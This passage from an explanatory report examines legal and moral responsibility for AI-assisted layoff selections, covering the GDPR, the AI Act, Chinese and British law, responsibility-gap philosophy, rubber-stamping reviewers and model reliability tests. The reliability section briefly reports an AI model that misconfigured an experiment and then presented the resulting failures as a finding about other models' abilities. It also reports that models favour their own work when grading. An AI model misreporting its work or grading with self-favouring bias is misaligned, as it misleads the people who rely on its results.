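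Other Chinese rules matter more for the logistics company's ten cuts. An employer that dismisses at least 20 people, or at least 10 percent of its workforce, for economic reasons must explain the situation to the union or all staff 30 days ahead, listen to their views and report its plan to the labour authorities. Cutting ten of 100 jobs exactly meets the 10 percent threshold. The procedure allows layoffs for major technological innovation if they are still necessary after the employer has tried changing contracts, so the court rulings don't prevent AI layoffs altogether.

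The company would also have to give priority to keeping people with long or open-ended contracts and those who are their family's only earner and have children or elderly relatives to support. A list sorted by output could easily conflict with that. The company also couldn't treat a low rank as proof of incompetence. In a guiding case published by the Supreme People's Court in 2013, the telecommunications company ZTE had dismissed a salesman after poor appraisals. The court that decided the case held that ranking last doesn't show that someone can't do the job, since somebody must be last in any ranking.

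China's data protection law of 2021 comes closest to Article 22. Someone affected in a major way by an automated decision can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means. The planner could use this right to refuse if the manager's approval was a formality, but none of the four rulings tested it.

### Employer, provider or reviewer

Nearly all of these rules put the main duty on the employer:

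| Rule | Who has the duty | Effect on the ten cuts in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The employer, or a company that scores people on its own account | Probably unlawful if the manager's approval was a formality |
| AI Act | The provider and the employer | None until December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | The platform | None, unless the workers are on a platform and national law is in place |
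| Collective redundancy directive | The employer | Consultation, in countries with the 10 percent threshold |
| British law | The employer | Individual consultation and a fair, explicable scoring system |
| Chinese law | The employer | Notice to staff, a report to officials and priority for certain workers |

The employer is the natural party to hold responsible because it decides to make the cuts, holds the records and can pay. But it is less able than the vendor to find a flaw in the software. If the software treats sick leave as zero output, 500 customers may each have to find the problem separately, and an employer with 100 staff is unlikely to have anyone who knows how to look for it.

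None of these rules ordinarily makes the manager who approved the list personally liable for a careless review. California's SB 947 likewise places its duties on the employer. This seems fair to the logistics manager, who may have had only twenty minutes because someone senior wanted the list that afternoon. The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive require the company to choose a competent reviewer and give her real authority. She could then correct errors like the one in the planner's score, but only for employees on her own list. The provider could correct how the system treats sick leave for every customer, and from December 2027 the AI Act will require providers to check new systems for such errors before selling them.

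## Arguments about responsibility as AI advisers improve

Philosophers disagree about who is responsible when a machine makes a harmful mistake. Some think that nobody may be responsible, and others think that too many people are. A separate argument about control is that as a machine's advice gets better, a manager has less reason to reject it and may end up approving decisions that she no longer really makes.

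### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a supposed case in which a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. The best-known argument for such gaps dates from 2004, when Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
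2. A learning machine can change its own rules while it operates, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. Nobody, therefore, has enough control over some of the things it does.
4. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

He concludes that there is a growing class of harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

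The instructions for an ordinary device divide responsibility between its maker and its user. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. Nobody can write such instructions for a machine that keeps changing. Matthias adds that statistics don't help, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best doesn't settle who is responsible when a self-adjusting lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor.

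The argument partly applies to the insurer that has to cut twelve of its sixty claims handlers. If a conventional program counts parental leave as months without output, there is no responsibility gap, because someone wrote or accepted that rule and could have found the mistake. The argument applies better to a language model. When Roy and colleagues changed only the surname on a résumé, one model's score changed by 23 points, and no manager or engineer could have predicted that particular result.

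Parts of Matthias's argument fit layoffs badly. Many of his machines act before anyone can step in, like the computer that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower, whereas a layoff list has no effect until a person acts on it. Employers also don't need learning machines to choose whom to lay off, since they were using seniority long before such software existed.

In his example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers having an expert check the output. He rejects the idea because the program is meant for places with no expert, and if an expert were available to check every machine, nobody would need the machines. That is reasonable for a remote clinic, but the insurer already employs managers who know the claims handlers and could review all sixty in about two working days.

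### Holding the employer to its choice

An employer can foresee that a model will misjudge someone, even if it can't foresee whom. If it uses the model anyway, it has taken a risk with other people's jobs and can fairly be held responsible for that choice. Johannes Himmelreich makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He thinks commanders have control over whether such weapons cause harm, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. An executive who orders layoffs and approves the software is in a comparable position, but has far more time to think.

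In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that technology creates no such gap because holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new machines. Matthias first asks whether anyone had control, while Tigard pays more attention to how people demand explanations and assign blame in practice. Oimann and Tollon (2024) think researchers in this debate often talk past each other because they don't state such assumptions. Workers can act without resolving the disagreement, as Meta's employees did when they demanded an explanation from the company without first establishing who controlled its software.

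Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to show when they occur and why they would matter. Suppose the insurer tested its model thoroughly, had good evidence that it made fewer mistakes than managers, and gave reviewers plenty of time, but the model still put one handler on the layoff list for a bad reason that nobody could have discovered. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. If the insurer has to pay her anyway, she gets compensation and the insurer has a reason to reduce errors, so it is fair to ask what is still missing. One answer is an explanation she could use to show her next employer that her work wasn't the problem.

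The documented layoffs differ greatly from that blameless case. Someone at the health department chose to allow only one weekend for checking its data, and people can criticise that choice without a theory of learning machines.

### Too many responsible people

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when AI causes harm, the usual problem is that too many people are responsible. He relies on what he calls strict moral answerability, under which someone is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. Answering means giving her reasons, saying what care she took and sometimes apologising.

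A manager who acts on an AI's layoff recommendation can be answerable for the cuts without being at fault. Kiener borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. This differs from strict liability, under which a defendant has to pay however careful he was. The driver can escape blame by showing that he took care, but he still owes the parents an answer.

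On this view, holding one more person responsible doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility. (The slider in Nyilasy and colleagues' bank experiments forced participants to divide a fixed total.) If the insurer's program counts leave as zero output, the people answerable to the handler could include the engineer who decided how to treat blanks, the analyst who loaded the records, the manager who approved the list and the executive who set the deadline.

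Responsibility is harder to assign to the developer of a general-purpose model. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system has a duty to guard against the risks normally associated with it. Someone using a chatbot to rank claims handlers for layoffs is hardly one of those risks, unless the developer advertises the chatbot for that sort of work.

Who has to answer for a layoff also depends on who helped cause it. The health department says the wrong performance ratings did not affect the dismissals because it eliminated whole offices. If that is true, the people who kept those ratings did not contribute to the dismissals, and under Kiener's test they would have to explain the bad records but not the lost jobs.

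Kiener argues that holding everyone answerable is impractical, while singling out a few people is arbitrary and unjust. The first claim is less convincing for a layoff than for a self-driving car, which may involve engineers, testers, regulators and consultants at many organisations. The insurer could probably get everyone who shaped its list into one meeting. It is hard for the handler to hold them answerable because she doesn't know who they are and they don't have to reply to her.

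A laid-off worker might do better to hold the company responsible. *Uncovering the gap* argues that these cases come down either to the older problem of "many hands", in which many people each contribute a little to a harm, or to the question of whether a collective body can be responsible. A company is a good candidate for collective responsibility, since it can apologise, pay compensation and give the worker her job back.

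### Blame for the nearest person

People can also hold the wrong person responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the human closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. They received much of the blame, although the automation had helped leave them unprepared.

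Ben Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), describes a related problem he calls quasi-automation, in which a person rubber-stamps the output of an automated system. His examples include border searches based on airline passenger data and content moderation on social media. He notes that rules for purely automated decisions stop applying once a human takes part, even if the human adds nothing. California's ban on sole reliance and Article 22 of the GDPR both give employers an incentive to add a nominal reviewer, although courts can look at what the reviewer actually did.

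The logistics manager who approved ten names after twenty minutes could be both a rubber stamp and a crumple zone. His approval lets the company say a human made the decision. If the route planner later complains, the company can also say he should have noticed her sick leave. Whether it is fair to blame him depends on what he could have done. Most of the blame belongs higher up if someone senior gave him only twenty minutes and a list of scores, but he was careless if he could have taken two days and didn't bother.

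Blaming a line manager who only delivers the news is even more likely to be unfair, but it is probably fair to blame the executive, because she set the target and the deadline.

There isn't much evidence that people who review an AI's layoff recommendations get blamed for the cuts. None of the employers in the documented cases publicly blamed a named reviewer, and the law mostly makes the employer liable. The bank experiments, in which people held an employee more responsible when his partner was an AI, suggest that it could happen. Reviewers might also be blamed privately, through a bad appraisal or a missed promotion.

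### When the adviser is usually right

Rubber-stamping sounds like a fault of lazy or rushed managers, but as advice improves it can start to look sensible. Suppose a manager notices 60 percent of a program's wrong recommendations and mistakenly objects to 10 percent of the right ones. These invented figures show what happens over 1,000 recommendations if the program improves and she doesn't:

| | Program is wrong 20% of the time | Program is wrong 2% of the time |
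|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong ones she overrides | 120 | 12 |
| Right ones she overrides | 80 | 98 |
| Share of her overrides that are correct | 60% | 11% |
| Mistakes left after her review | 160 | 106 |

Her review reduces mistakes from 200 to 160 with the worse program but raises them from 20 to 106 with the better one. An employer who saw these results would reasonably ask her to justify every override, but would have no similar reason to question her when she agreed, so she would soon learn that agreeing is safer. After a few years she might override almost nothing, and might have lost the habit of forming her own view. She would still have the authority to change any name, but in practice the program and the people who configured it would determine who was laid off.

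Matthias says a person can't really supervise a machine that has better information than she does. A program that has read every claim file and email at the insurer would have that advantage over the head of claims. Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis is consistent with this, since involving people made results worse in tasks where the AI outperformed them.

Executives have long deferred to experts. A chief executive needs a good reason to ignore the company's lawyer, yet people still consider her in charge. She can also question the lawyer, sue him for negligence or ask another lawyer, who is likely to make different mistakes. But asking an AI model again is a poor way to check its advice, and if hundreds of employers use the same model, they may all repeat its mistakes.

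A more serious objection is that the table depends on knowing which recommendations were wrong. Employers rarely find this out after a layoff, so a program's reputation will come largely from other work, such as coding or data analysis, where people can check the results. Managers could come to defer to the program on layoffs without good evidence that it chooses well.

The table also gives every mistake equal weight, though the 12 correct overrides might include a dismissal that would have broken the law. An employer could ask the manager to look mainly for errors she can readily recognise, such as leave missing from the records or work credited to the wrong person. That should reduce mistaken objections without turning her review into a formality.

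### The case for relying on software more

Supporters of a larger role for software can point out that managers also choose badly. A manager may protect a friend, punish someone who complained or prefer people similar to himself. In *Meacham*, managers' own scores led to a layoff that fell almost entirely on older workers.

An auditor can also test a program in ways that nobody can test a manager. He can correct the handler's four months of leave, run the ranking again and see whether she stays on the list. He can do the same for all sixty handlers before anyone loses a job. A manager asked whether he would still have put her on the list can only say what he thinks he would have done, and he knows which answer would look bad.

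This advantage depends on the employer keeping the data, the instructions and the exact version of the model. If a manager deletes a conversation with a chatbot, the decision is harder to audit than one recorded in a memo. The auditor should also test the decisions themselves rather than rely on the model's explanations, since Arcuschin and colleagues found that explanations often omitted factors that had changed the outcome.

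Even a very accurate program couldn't settle which criteria for layoffs are right. If it could predict exactly how many claims each handler at an insurance company would close next year, the company would still have to decide whether to keep the fastest handlers, the ones who train everyone else, or those who have worked there longest. German law counts age and family obligations, while many American employers would look mainly at performance, and better forecasts wouldn't resolve that difference. They can even make things worse, because a program that correctly predicts who will take parental leave gives the company a new way to discriminate.

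Accurate assessments of individual employees also don't settle whether the insurer should lay off anyone. It might instead cut everybody's hours, accept a lower profit for a year or wait for people to retire. A capable model could give good advice on this choice, perhaps better than the finance department's, and point out consequences the executive had missed. But the choice is partly about whose interests should give way, and being good at prediction doesn't entitle an adviser to decide that for the owners and the staff.

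A manager who asks a chatbot for "the twelve people to let go" has let it choose the criteria as well as the names, and nobody may notice. An employer can prevent this by writing down the criteria before any person or program ranks the staff.

### How reliable current models are

In open-ended work, the best current models still make mistakes that a competent employee would be expected to avoid. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In its October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees.

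Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. A score of 100 percent would have meant Epoch could hand the work over. The models did better at clearly defined tasks than at ones involving judgement. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first attempt.

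One of the mistakes was to treat missing data as bad performance, as a program does when it counts parental leave as zero output. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Epoch published another round of results in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities and are newer versions of the models that did best in October. New versions are arriving so quickly that these results may soon be out of date.

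Personnel records are often scattered and inconsistent, so tests of how AI handles large collections of workplace files are relevant. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes one such test, with projects built from thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3 percent of the tasks. Newer models have come out since.

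Models have done better at commenting on other people's work. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports on a test of feedback for draft research papers. GPT-5.5, acting as the judge, favoured Claude's feedback over reports by paid experts. Former journal editors also favoured the AI feedback, which makes it less likely that the result only reflected an AI judge's bias towards AI writing. However, giving useful comments on a draft is quite different from ranking colleagues fairly, and nobody loses a job over a poor comment, because the writer can ignore it.

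AI advisers may not lose every bias as they become more capable. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were at least as biased towards their own work as less advanced ones, and sometimes more so. If an employer's managers write performance reviews with a chatbot, the next version of that chatbot may not score the reviews more fairly.

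None of these tests involved choosing people to dismiss. The closest management test here, by Ozturk Birim and colleagues, covered only three flawed orders and used models from 2025. Researchers could test whether a current model notices that an employee was on leave, since that has a right answer. Grading a model's choice between a fast handler and one who trains the others would be much harder.

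### Comparing the remedies

**Strict employer liability.** The law could make an employer pay for every wrongful selection, however carefully it chose or checked the software. The handler wouldn't have to show which engineer or manager made the mistake, and the insurer couldn't defend itself by blaming a model it didn't understand. Leave law already comes close to this. Small employers could insure against the cost, much as Matthias describes society spreading the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

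The rule would work best where the law defines what an employer did wrong, as it does when workers are penalised for taking leave. It would help less when the choice of whom to lay off was lawful but foolish, because a court would first have to decide who should have been chosen. It would not help a worker who never learns that software scored her. If the payments are small, an employer may treat them as an ordinary cost of layoffs, which is also a weakness of the Chinese awards.

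The insurer could name one person who has to explain each of the twelve dismissals. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by an AI system, before or after it happens. Someone who agreed to this role would not be unjustly singled out, and the handler would know whom to ask.

However, an employer could easily name a junior personnel officer as the decider, leaving her to take the blame for cuts she had no power to change. The decider should be senior enough to reject the software's list or ask for a smaller cut, and should have to give a specific reason for laying off each person. Otherwise, she may explain as little as Kennedy did when he took responsibility for the health department's layoffs.

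The law could place duties on vendors, because only the vendor can correct a flaw for all its customers at once. A vendor could have to state how its product treats months with no data, test it on workers who have taken leave, and warn every customer when it finds a mistake. An average accuracy figure wouldn't be enough, since a product could be accurate overall and still be wrong about most people on leave. The EU's AI Act will impose some duties of this kind from December 2027.

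These duties wouldn't cover every case. A vendor can't tell whether the insurer's leave records are correct, and a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot may not know that a manager has used it for a layoff. Employers might also check less carefully if they believed the vendor had already checked.

**Worker participation.** Staff or their representatives could discuss the criteria, and whether cuts are necessary, before anyone ranks people. Each handler could also see her own record in time to correct it. This would be inexpensive, and she would probably notice the missing four months because she knows when she was on leave. Of the four remedies, only this one gives workers a say in the criteria and the need for cuts, which can't be settled by making the system more accurate.

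Participation takes time, and most American private-sector workers have no union to organise it. Workers also have conflicting interests. A majority with long service might support dismissing the newest staff first, even if most of those staff are women. The employer would therefore still have to check the result for discrimination.

Better advice would weaken some of these remedies more than others. Naming a person as the decider works only if that person exercises real judgement, which becomes harder as the reasons for agreeing with the software get stronger. The insurer would still be liable even if its managers had stopped making independent choices. Workers would have as much reason as before to help set the criteria, and each handler would still be the person most likely to notice that her own leave was missing.
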